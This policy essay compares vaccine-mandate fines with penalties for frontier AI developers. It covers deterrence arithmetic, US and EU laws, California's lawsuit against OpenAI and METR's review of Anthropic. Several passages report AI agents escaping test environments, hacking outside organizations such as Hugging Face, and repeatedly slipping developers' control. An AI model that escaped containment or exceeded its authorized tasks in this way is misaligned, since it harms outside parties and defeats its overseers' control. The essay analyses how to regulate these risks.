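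Some laws also take back the gain from a violation. The condition then becomes p × (F + G) > G, so the fine needs to exceed only G × (1 − p)/p. When p is 0.5, this halves the necessary fine from twice the gain to the gain itself. It makes little difference when violations usually go unnoticed, since at a p of 0.1 the necessary fine falls only from ten times the gain to nine times.

A developer's gain from breaking a rule also depends on whether its rivals comply. If it skips a required delay while they wait, it has the market for its new model to itself. Legislators should therefore base the fine on what a developer could gain when most other companies obey, since that is when breaking the rule is most profitable.

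### Fines and coverage in 29 countries

Several European countries have fined parents of unvaccinated children for decades, so researchers can compare them with countries that don't. *Mandatory Vaccination in Europe* (Vaz et al., 2020) examined 29 countries. Measles coverage was 3.71 percentage points higher in those with a mandate (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 5.74), and pertussis (whooping cough) coverage was 2.14 points higher. Each additional €500 on the maximum fine was associated with measles coverage 0.8 points higher and pertussis coverage 1.1 points higher.

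At that rate, a fine of €1,750 would restore the 2.8 points of measles coverage that American kindergartens have lost in six years. But the comparison is weak evidence that raising a fine would raise coverage. Some central and eastern European countries inherited their mandates and a habit of near-universal childhood vaccination from the communist period, and coverage there might be high without any fine. The bias could also run the other way. Italy extended its mandate in 2017 because coverage had fallen, and countries that legislate in response to falling coverage make mandates look less effective than they are.

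The €500 figure has other problems. The estimate is based on only 29 countries, so one or two unusually large fines can change it a great deal. The maximum fine in a statute may be far from what parents pay, and €500 is a heavier burden for a Bulgarian family than for a Belgian one.

Vaz and colleagues also found that mandates were associated with fewer measles cases, but only in countries that allowed no nonmedical exemptions, where the rate was 86% lower. They found no significant association between mandates and pertussis cases. The measles result fits the evidence that easy exemptions weaken a mandate.

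### COVID-19 fines in Greece, Italy and Austria

Greece and Italy provide stronger evidence because their COVID-19 mandates applied only from a certain age, which left slightly younger people as a comparison group. Greece announced in late 2021 that unvaccinated people aged 60 and over would have to pay €100 a month. In January 2022, Italy introduced a single €100 fine for unvaccinated people aged 50 and over.

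*Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine mandates in raising vaccination rates among the elderly* (Di Gregorio, Apostolopoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured how the rate of first doses changed in the targeted age groups relative to younger groups. Announcing the mandate multiplied the rate by 4.36 in Greece (95% confidence interval 3.57 to 5.32) and by 2.90 in Italy (2.37 to 3.56).

The multipliers are large partly because few older people were still getting first doses by then. In absolute terms, Di Gregorio and colleagues attribute 176,428 first doses to the Greek mandate and 316,192 to the Italian one. At the end of 2022, 9.5% of Greeks in the targeted group, or roughly 285,000 of about 3 million people, were still unvaccinated. The mandate therefore seems to have led about two in five of those who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated to get a first dose. The same calculation for Italy,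 where 4.9% remained unvaccinated, gives about one in five.

Most of these people got their first dose before the mandate took effect because they expected a fine, which is how deterrence should work. Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the mandates got complacent people vaccinated but not hesitant ones.

The estimates assume that, without the mandate, older and younger people's vaccination rates would have moved together. But the Omicron variant was spreading that winter and was more dangerous to older people, which may have given them more reason to get vaccinated. Italy's one-time €100 fine was also only part of the penalty. Workers aged 50 and over soon needed proof of vaccination or recovery to enter their workplace, and losing their wages would cost them far more than the fine.

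Austria threatened much larger fines of up to €3,600, but Di Gregorio and colleagues found no visible rise in vaccination after the announcement. The government suspended the law in March 2022, shortly before officials were due to start issuing fines. At the end of that year, 13.8% of adults were still unvaccinated. If Austrians thought they had a 2% chance of paying €3,600, the expected cost was only €72, which is less than a Greek pensioner could expect to pay in a month.

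That explanation is plausible but unproven. Austria's mandate covered all adults, so researchers had no younger group to compare them with and could have missed a modest effect. The announcement also coincided with the confusing changes in lockdown rules that Kuznetsova and colleagues blame for the fall in Austrian doses.

Kuznetsova and colleagues, however, found no significant change in Greece after the announcement, and 1,932 fewer doses a day when the mandate took effect. Their count covered every dose given in the country, including boosters, and averaged 53,884 a day. If all the extra first doses that Di Gregorio and colleagues found had been given in the seven weeks before the mandate began, they would have added only about 3,600 a day. A change of that size is easy to miss during a booster campaign, so the study of first doses in the targeted ages is the better guide.

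A credible fine might similarly change developers' behavior before any regulator collects one. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but a company that expects to be fined for failing one has reason to hire staff and fix problems in 2027. A draft bill in the US House would override state laws on AI development for three years. A company that expects it to pass has less reason to prepare and may discount a state fine, much as Austrians seem to have discounted theirs.

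### Australia's withheld payments

Since 1998, Australia has withheld family payments and childcare subsidies from parents who don't vaccinate their children, but until 2016 parents could keep the money by lodging a conscientious objection (Degeling, Leask and colleagues, 2023, *Public values to guide childhood vaccination mandates*). The 2016 law, known as No Jab No Pay, ended that exemption, so it mainly tightened an existing penalty.

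The law applied to every state at once, so researchers had no unaffected state for comparison and have instead examined where coverage changed most. Burns and colleagues describe an analysis of national data from 2014 to 2018 in which coverage rose most in areas with lower incomes and greater dependence on benefits. It rose less in richer areas where coverage had initially been low. Another study, of older children catching up on missed vaccines, found larger increases among the poorest children and among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children. Catch-up was lower in remote areas.

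The design of the payments helps explain this pattern. Since 2012, families have qualified only if their income is low enough, so F shrinks as income rises and is zero for the rich. Of the 31 non-vaccinating parents interviewed in northern New South Wales, 26 said the law had little financial effect on them. Some earned too much to receive the payments, some had decided to go without them, and others rarely used childcare.

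Rich parents also object more strongly to vaccines, and the studies can't show how much of their weaker response came from those objections and how much from the smaller penalty.

The penalty also discouraged some parents from vaccinating. In a national survey of 429 parents, 2.6% said the law had prompted them to vaccinate, while 1.2% said it had made them less likely to consider it. Most of the others had no need to change, since 93.5% of parents said their youngest child was up to date. People's accounts of their own motives are unreliable, but the survey suggests that resentment may offset some of the gain in vaccination.

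It is unclear whether losing payments or losing a childcare place influences parents more. Parents in a Victorian evaluation said the lost payments were more likely to influence them. But at a hospital vaccination clinic, 8% to 9% of families cited the childcare rules as a reason for coming, while 5% to 6% cited the payments.

Australians also disagree about whether the penalty is fair. Degeling and colleagues assembled four juries of ordinary citizens, 51 people in all, who heard evidence for two days. 28 jurors supported withholding payments from parents who don't vaccinate, and 21 opposed it. Only 13 supported excluding children from school, and 35 opposed it. Many jurors preferred reducing a parent's income to restricting a child's education, while opponents of withholding payments objected that it would hurt poor families most. The researchers excluded known vaccine opponents from the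 juries, so the votes probably overstate public support.

Fining an AI developer likewise spares its customers, and the objection about poverty hardly applies to the largest companies.

Withholding a payment, like restricting school entry, requires families to prove vaccination, so p is close to 1. Many US states give data centers tax breaks, and they could likewise reserve these for AI developers that show they have taken the required safety measures. A developer that rents its computers from another company would be affected only if that company passed on the loss of the tax break.

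### When people treat a fine as a price

A small fine can do worse than no fine. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of ten daycare centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centers began charging parents 10 shekels, about $3, for picking up their children more than ten minutes late. The other four charged no fine throughout the study.

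Late pickups about doubled at the six centers, with no comparable change at the other four. The six centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness stayed high.

The fine made lateness more expensive, so something else that had kept parents on time must have weakened. Suppose guilt about keeping a teacher waiting deters a parent as much as a charge of s would. A fine may make lateness feel like a service the parent has paid for, which reduces the guilt to the equivalent of a smaller charge, t. The total deterrent then changes from s to p × F + t, where p × F is the expected fine. If p × F is less than s − t, the total deterrent is weaker than it was before the fine.

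Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents, who hadn't known how the center would respond if they were often late, may have learned from the 10-shekel fine that the worst response was mild. They would still have known this after the center withdrew the fine.

Fines of €100 for not getting vaccinated against COVID-19 did not backfire in Greece or Italy, so people don't always treat a modest fine as a price. Those fines were much larger than $3, and they came with laws and public campaigns that presented vaccination as a duty.

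For AI developers, a low maximum fine carries both risks from the daycare study. Some executives may hold back an unsafe model because they think releasing it would be wrong, or because they don't know how the government would react. If a statute sets the maximum at $1 million, they can budget for the fine. Nobody has tested whether companies respond this way, and their decisions may depend less on guilt than a parent's do.

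Legislators can reduce the danger by making clear that paying a fine doesn't exempt a company from the requirement. A company fined for missing an audit should still have to complete the audit, and a court can order it to do so.

### What AI laws can charge

The largest fines now available come from the EU. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan notes that refusing a request for information is itself a violation. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission took its first enforcement steps on September 1, 2026, when it sent such requests to more than 30 companies.

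Maximum fines in American states are far lower. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million in an earlier version, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also caps fines for repeat violations at $3 million.

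Members of Congress have proposed fines that grow each day, although Congress has passed none of these bills:

| Bill | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Schatz and Warner) | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026 (Warner) | At least $100,000 per day while the model remains available |
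| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | At least $1 million per day |

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced their bill on September 24, 2026. It would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release. They and a colleague, Andy Kim, tried to force a vote on the bill, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). The figure for the FRONTIER Act comes from *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

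Warner's other bill targets developers that don't register a model or don't give its weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, as PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* explains. The 2025 bill would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model unless it takes part in a federal testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

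If a law sets only a maximum fine, a regulator can settle for a token amount, and a developer's lawyers will expect that. A minimum rules out token fines, but it can backfire if officials decide that it is too harsh for a minor lapse and let the violation pass.

### How large a fine would deter a developer

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to wait six weeks before releasing a new model, and one of them would gain $1 billion by ignoring it. No current US state law requires such a wait. The $1 billion is an assumption, but a plausible one for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or about $7.8 billion every six weeks.

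The quarter had 92 days, so Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum penalties with that revenue. It also shows the detection probability needed to deter, which is the chance that the company is caught and pays. This is calculated by dividing the $1 billion gain by each penalty.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Detection probability needed |
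|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Impossible (1,000 times certainty) |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | Impossible (333 times certainty) |
| Schatz–Warner bill, six weeks | $10.5 million | 82 minutes | Impossible (95 times certainty) |
| FRONTIER Act, six weeks | $42 million | 5.5 hours | Impossible (24 times certainty) |
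| EU, 3% of four such quarters | $2.04 billion | 11 days | 49% |

Only the EU's maximum fine could deter this developer. Under the American laws and bills in the table, the developer would profit from ignoring the delay even if it knew it would be caught. The Schatz–Warner penalty would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years, to reach $1 billion. To deter the violation within six weeks, a daily fine would have to exceed $23.8 million if detection were certain, or $47.6 million if the chance of detection were 50%.

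The American totals would rise if a regulator could count several violations at once. A developer that skipped a delay might also have broken its published safety framework and misled the public about it. But three violations at $250,000 a day each would come to only $31.5 million over six weeks. Exceeding $1 billion would take at least 96 simultaneous violations, each certain to bring the full fine.

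The calculation leaves out some consequences of getting caught. Customers may leave, engineers may resign, and legislators may pass a stricter law. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals might fear these more than the fine. But regulators rarely have reason to impose the maximum fine on a first offender. If the Commission imposed half the maximum, the required probability would rise from 49% to 98%.

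Fast growth weakens the EU fine further, because the Act bases the cap on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would be $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million, which is too small to deter a $1 billion gain even if detection were certain. A fine decided a year later would have a much higher cap, so in this industry a slow investigation can lead to a larger penalty. Legislators could avoid the lag by basing the cap on turnover in the most recent quarter, multiplied by four.

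### Daily, turnover-based and personal penalties

A daily fine gives a company a reason to stop a violation quickly, so it suits duties that continue over time, such as protecting model weights or completing an overdue audit. It is much less suited to a single irreversible act, such as publishing a model's weights, because people can keep the copies they downloaded even if the developer takes the weights down the next day.

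The law also has to specify when a fine starts to accrue. A company that conceals a violation for a year owes a year of fines if they accrue from the first day of the violation, whereas if they accrue only after the regulator sends a notice, the company can break the rule without penalty until it is caught and then comply. Greece's monthly fine began on a fixed date for everyone, so no one could delay it by going unnoticed.

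A fine based on revenue grows with the company, so legislators don't have to keep raising it. Australia's withheld payments do almost the reverse, shrinking as a family's income rises. But revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in a quarter when its revenue was $17 billion, so it would have to pay a fine from money it had raised or borrowed. For a startup with huge investment and no sales, three percent of revenue is nothing, and the EU's fallback of €15 million may be less than the startup spends on computing in a week.

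A fine based on worldwide turnover can be very large for a company with other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and 3% of that is about $12 billion. Its fine would be several times larger than Anthropic's for the same violation, even if Google earned less from its AI models. This helps deterrence, because a rich parent company could otherwise absorb a fine that would hurt a specialist developer, but the larger fine is harder to justify as a measure of harm.

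Parents who refuse a vaccine pay the fine themselves. In a company, executives decide whether to take a safety measure, but shareholders pay most of the penalty. An executive who releases a model early may collect a bonus and leave before the regulator acts. A personal penalty falls on the person who makes the decision, and it can be much smaller because it only has to outweigh that person's gain. Suppose an early release earns the company $1 billion and an executive $10 million, and the probability of detection is one half. A fine on the company would have to exceed $2 billion to deter the release, while a fine on the executive would have to exceed only $20 million.

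In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. The state is asking the court to hold Altman personally liable for harm to its residents. It also seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The claims rest on consumer protection, negligence and similar general laws, not on a statute about frontier models.

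Personal penalties can be difficult to apply in a large company, where decisions are spread across many people and it is hard to prove who chose to skip a test. Executives who face ruin may also avoid asking questions whose answers could be used against them. Making an executive sign a statement that the required tests took place would help with both problems, since the signer could no longer plead ignorance. The law would also have to forbid the company from covering the executive's fine.

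### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now testing what a state can do under older laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, which officials had said fell below SB 53's threshold for incident reports. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

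The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models that it knew could carry out cyberattacks, then tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

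OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. It would reach $1 billion at 200,000 violations by each defendant, and OpenAI has many more customers than that in California. The penalty could therefore be large, but a developer can't predict which method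 a court will use, so the threat is too vague to guide a decision about a particular test.

California also asks for restitution and for any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged violations. Taking back the profits lowers the fine needed to deter violations, as the formula above shows, but the profit from a careless test of an unreleased model is hard to estimate. OpenAI probably saved time, because it could keep developing the model without stopping to build a better test environment.

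The requested court orders may matter more than the money. They would require OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. If a judge ordered specific changes to how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents, those safety measures would become compulsory. OpenAI couldn't just pay to ignore the order, because courts can keep increasing the penalties for disobedience and can punish the people responsible. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could go on testing as before.

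When a state relies on a company's own promises, lawyers may advise companies to promise less, since a developer that says little about its safety practices gives the state less to challenge as misleading. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the danger itself rather than the company's statements. The suit could also discourage developers from disclosing accidents, since the state is using incidents that OpenAI admitted. Smaller penalties for promptly reported incidents would give developers a reason to keep disclosing them.

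### Why a fine after a catastrophe may be uncollectable

A fine can't take more than a company has. If W is the most that a court could collect, the condition for deterrence becomes:

p × min(F, W) > G

The limit on what a company can pay hardly matters for a missed audit, but it is decisive for a fine that depends on harm. Suppose a developer gains $1 billion by skipping a safety measure, and skipping it adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. If a court could seize only $50 billion from the company, its expected payment is 1% of that, or $500 million. The company still profits from skipping the measure, even though the expected harm to others is ten times its gain.

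Raising the fine to $1 trillion would change nothing, because the company could still pay only $50 billion. It might have even less, since the disaster would probably destroy its share price and drive away its customers, and lenders and injured people would claim whatever was left. Liability insurance could add some money, though no policy is likely to cover a loss of this size. Fining executives adds very little, since their fortunes are small compared with the damage. In an extreme catastrophe, there might be no working court to collect the fine.

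Vaccine mandates avoid this problem because they penalize the missed vaccination itself, whether or not it leads to an infection. If governments instead charged parents for outbreaks their unvaccinated children caused, it would often be impossible to prove which child was responsible, and few families could pay.

AI laws can work the same way by penalizing a company for skipping a required test or delay while it is still solvent. In the example above, if skipping the measure had a 49% chance of being detected, a fine of $2.04 billion would be enough, and the company could pay it. SB 53 already penalizes failures such as not publishing a safety framework or not following it, so the state can act before anyone is hurt. But its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it would have to be at least a thousand times larger to outweigh a gain of $1 billion.

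## Checking who has complied

A fine for skipping a safety measure deters companies only if the authority can find out that they skipped it. Compliance with a vaccine mandate is easy to check. A nurse gives a dose and records it, and the entry stays true for as long as the child is at school. The nurse gains nothing by recording a dose that a child never had. A school secretary can check the entry in a minute, without medical knowledge. Even so, many American children attend school without a complete record, often because nobody makes the school enforce the rule.

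### Australia's register

Australia keeps vaccination records for people of all ages in one national database, the Australian Immunisation Register. The clinician who gives a dose reports it to the register. The federal benefits agency checks a child's vaccination status there before paying the family benefits and childcare subsidies that depend on it. In states with childcare entry rules, parents show the center a statement from the register.

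Yap and Attwell explain that doctors enter medical exemptions on the same register and must give a recognized reason, such as a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose.

Since everyone relies on the same register entry, a family can lose both its payments and its childcare place if that entry is wrong. *What happens at two?*, a study of low toddler coverage in regional Western Australia, cites a 2014–15 survey that found the register's predecessor was often wrong because it was missing vaccinations that clinicians had given. The current register also contains errors, some from typing mistakes and some from incompatible software in clinics.

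According to *The pot calling the kettle black*, more than 40% of the errors in a Canadian register came from missing facts that would have reduced the number of doses a child needed, such as a late start or a dose given in another region. Another 25% came from failing to record that a child had already had chickenpox. Errors like these make children who are protected appear in the records as if they weren't.

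Even a low error rate matters when most families comply. If 95% of children are vaccinated and the register misses 2% of those children, it will wrongly list 1.9% of all children as unvaccinated, along with the 5% who really are. More than a quarter of the families it flags will have complied, so officials should contact a family before they withhold anything.

A stricter mandate can also leave officials knowing less about why people haven't complied. Attwell and Navin point out that when Australia abolished conscientious objection, it stopped collecting data on who was refusing vaccines. Officials could no longer use the data to tell parents who had once registered an objection from parents who had forgotten an appointment.

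### Schools that admit children without records

In the 2018–19 school year, under-vaccinated kindergartners without an exemption outnumbered exempt kindergartners in 25 US states, according to the CDC's *Vaccination Coverage with Selected Vaccines and Exemption Rates Among Children in Kindergarten*. Many of those without an exemption were attending during a grace period or on provisional enrollment (also called conditional admission), which 47 states allowed.

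The use of grace periods and provisional enrollment varies greatly between states. The CDC report *Vaccination Coverage for Selected Vaccines, Exemption Rates, and Provisional Enrollment* shows that 7.6% of Arkansas kindergartners were in a grace period or provisionally enrolled in 2016–17, while only 1.4% had an exemption. In California, the share in a grace period or provisionally enrolled fell from 4.4% to 1.9% in a year as school staff learned the criteria.

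Washington State law required principals to exclude any child who had no proof of vaccination or exemption. The State Auditor's Office studied why schools admitted these children anyway. According to its report, *Common Barriers to Compliance with Student Immunization Requirements* (2019), 8% of kindergartners lacked complete records in 2017–18. The real figure may have been higher, because the state database had gaps for 29 of the 295 school districts.

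The auditors examined four districts with low compliance, and principals in all four had chosen not to exclude children. Some staff said they would rather teach the children, and that they had a better chance of persuading parents while the child was still in school. No state agency had a duty to check what principals did. Districts with better compliance told parents early that exclusion was the law, sent frequent reminders, and assigned specific employees to track records. The audit compared only a few districts, so it can't show which of these practices raised compliance.

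*Impact of vaccine mandate on Tdap vaccination coverage among Illinois students 2014-15* reports compliance with a mandate for a booster against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough, using data on 1.15 million students at 3,201 schools. Only 1.27% of students had neither a vaccination record nor an exemption, but such noncompliance was 3.7 times as common in public schools as in private ones (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 4.8). Some of that gap may come from differences between public and private school families rather than from enforcement.

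The differences in Texas are larger. Statewide, 2.68% of kindergartners in 2024–25 had neither proof of measles vaccination nor an exemption, according to The Texas Tribune's *More Texas kindergarteners are coming to school without measles vaccination proof* (2025). The rates in some large school systems were far higher:

| School system | Neither proof nor exemption | How it described its enforcement |
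|---|---|---|
| KIPP Texas | 44% | Says it follows state requirements |
| Spring | 30% | Says it follows state rules, and blames enrollment and access problems |
| Austin | 23% | Sends children home after notifying parents three times |
| Dallas | 20% | Enrolls children, but says it tries to send them home until they comply |
| Houston | 7% | Does not exclude children |

Houston openly refuses to exclude anyone, yet it has the lowest rate of the five, so a district's stated policy does not reliably predict its results. The timing of the count also matters, because schools report in the first half of the year and Austin's rate had fallen to 6% by the following May. By then, school nurses had spent months contacting parents, and a measles outbreak in the state had probably frightened some of them.

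Texas law doesn't specify who must enforce the requirement, and schools have a financial reason not to. A district receives about $6,160 in basic funding for each student, and several large districts are losing enrollment.

California tries to reverse that incentive. If auditors find that a school admitted children without the required vaccines, its district can lose the attendance funding for those children and must write a plan to fix the problem (The LA Local). Districts lost more than $2.2 million in the 2023 and 2024 audits, including about $324,000 in Los Angeles, according to Hoodline (2026).

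Those sums are small for large districts, and results have been mixed. In San Francisco, auditors sampled 120 student records from 2023–24 and found that 35 lacked the required documents, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The share of sampled students with complete records rose from 71% to 81% in the next audit, but the district was out of compliance for the fourth year running, the outlet reports. The district now asks for records before enrollment and reminds families monthly about anything missing, according to LAist.

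Officials find it hardest to exclude people who have not complied when there are many of them. Washington, DC, postponed enforcing its COVID-19 vaccine mandate for students in November 2022, when 44% of children in its traditional public schools were unvaccinated. A law professor quoted by Education Week (2023) said mandates work when the gap to close is small. An AI regulator could face the same problem if most frontier developers missed the same deadline, because it would be reluctant to shut down most of the industry at once. Staggered deadlines would let it deal with one company at a time.

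### False COVID-19 certificates

COVID-19 certificates gave people a stronger motive to cheat, since a false one could get an adult into a restaurant or a workplace the same day. The EU's certificate had a QR code with a digital signature, which scanning apps could check. Changing the name or date would invalidate the signature.

But the signature only proved that an authorized body had issued the certificate. If a nurse emptied the syringe into a tissue and recorded a dose, the certificate was technically genuine. Italian police arrested health workers suspected of doing this. In Australia, patients seeking false exemption papers threatened doctors and offered them bribes, some worth thousands of dollars, according to Yap and Attwell. Nobody knows how many false entries there were, because a successful one looks the same as the record of a real vaccination.

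A signed report on an AI model would have the same weakness. The signature could show who wrote the report and that nobody had changed it, but readers would still have to trust the tester.

### Why AI safety measures are harder to confirm

A child's vaccination is finished after the last dose, but many AI safety measures have no end point. A developer has to protect a model's weights every day, so a good inspection in March is weak evidence of security in June. Models also change, and an evaluation of an earlier model doesn't show that the new one has been evaluated, just as an older sibling's vaccination record doesn't show that a child has been vaccinated. Model Republic recounts a case in which users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days while the company pointed to its evaluation of the previous one.

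The developer also decides what counts as safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The decision was cautious and expensive, but OpenAI set the bar and judged the result itself, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the models it did release had met the same standard.

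Sampling also works less well for AI models than for vaccination records. The 120 records from San Francisco give a fair picture of the district because one missing record matters about as much as another. But if a developer has 200 models in internal use and one is dangerous, an auditor who examines 10 at random has a 5% chance of picking it.

### Published frameworks and the Midas Project's allegation

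Under California's SB 53, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. They normally have 15 days to report a critical incident, but only 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Singer and colleagues, who defend this approach, say the state still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

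Anyone can compare a published framework with what a company later publishes about its models. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did this and alleges that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI's framework sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three for each danger, with different precautions for each tier. Forlini reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

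OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It did assess the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. The company calls that document the foundation of its approach and says the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project replies that the older document doesn't assess loss of control, even though OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

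This remains an allegation. Readers can see that the tiers are missing, but not whether OpenAI assigned them privately or took the corresponding precautions. Even so, a small nonprofit found the discrepancy using only public documents, so it takes few resources to check whether a company has published what it must, though it is much harder to check whether what it published is true.

A framework can also be unclear. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that had high cyber risk and could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Parents can't dispute what the vaccination schedule requires, because the health department wrote it and specifies the number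 of doses.

### The EU's information requests

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can request information from companies instead of relying on what they choose to publish. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mills says the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies on September 1. Both sources may be describing the same exercise.

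Providers of the most capable models had to answer additional questions about their systemic risk duties. The office has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on the models. The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful, since an employee may know about a test that the company skipped and left out of its answers.

A written answer is still the company's own account. The office can check it by demanding documents, running evaluations and asking for access to the model, but its evaluation unit has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request.

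Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, so officials could establish what happened and still find that no rule applied.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had much closer access to a developer than most outsiders get. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. Anthropic did not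 pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

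Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting research methods, since publishing them could increase the danger if it helps a less careful rival catch up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material was dangerous to reveal. A regulator with secure offices could read the full evidence without publishing it, much as a school can check a child's vaccination record without showing it to other parents.

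*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes other limits of the assessment. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from the company's records and interviews with its staff, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. That is adequate when a developer cooperates, but a company that wanted to mislead its assessor could tailor its records to do so.

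Even so, METR found things that the public would otherwise have missed. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, a confidential version put the central estimate just below 2 but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

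In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found a plainer mistake. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" when arguing that its models could not automate research. A company checking its own work might never have caught the error. METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was right because of other evidence, but said that the company's report did not establish it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

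### An outside test

The closest thing to a vaccination record might be an outside body's certificate that it had run a specified test on a specified model. The developer could register a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. An inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use, which would catch a company relying on test results from an earlier model. The fingerprint would not change if tools or instructions were added around the model, so the law would have to specify when those additions required another test.

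Cost is a minor obstacle. METR's assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks. If eight companies each needed four assessments of that size a year, the total would be 880 person-weeks, or about 19 full-time people. Computing would add to the cost, but the companies could easily afford it.

Finding qualified people to test AI systems would be harder than finding staff to give vaccines. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposed policy framework, warns that third-party audits would rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist, and that putting them in place would take years. When vaccine mandates were introduced, the vaccines already existed and clinics had staff who could give them.

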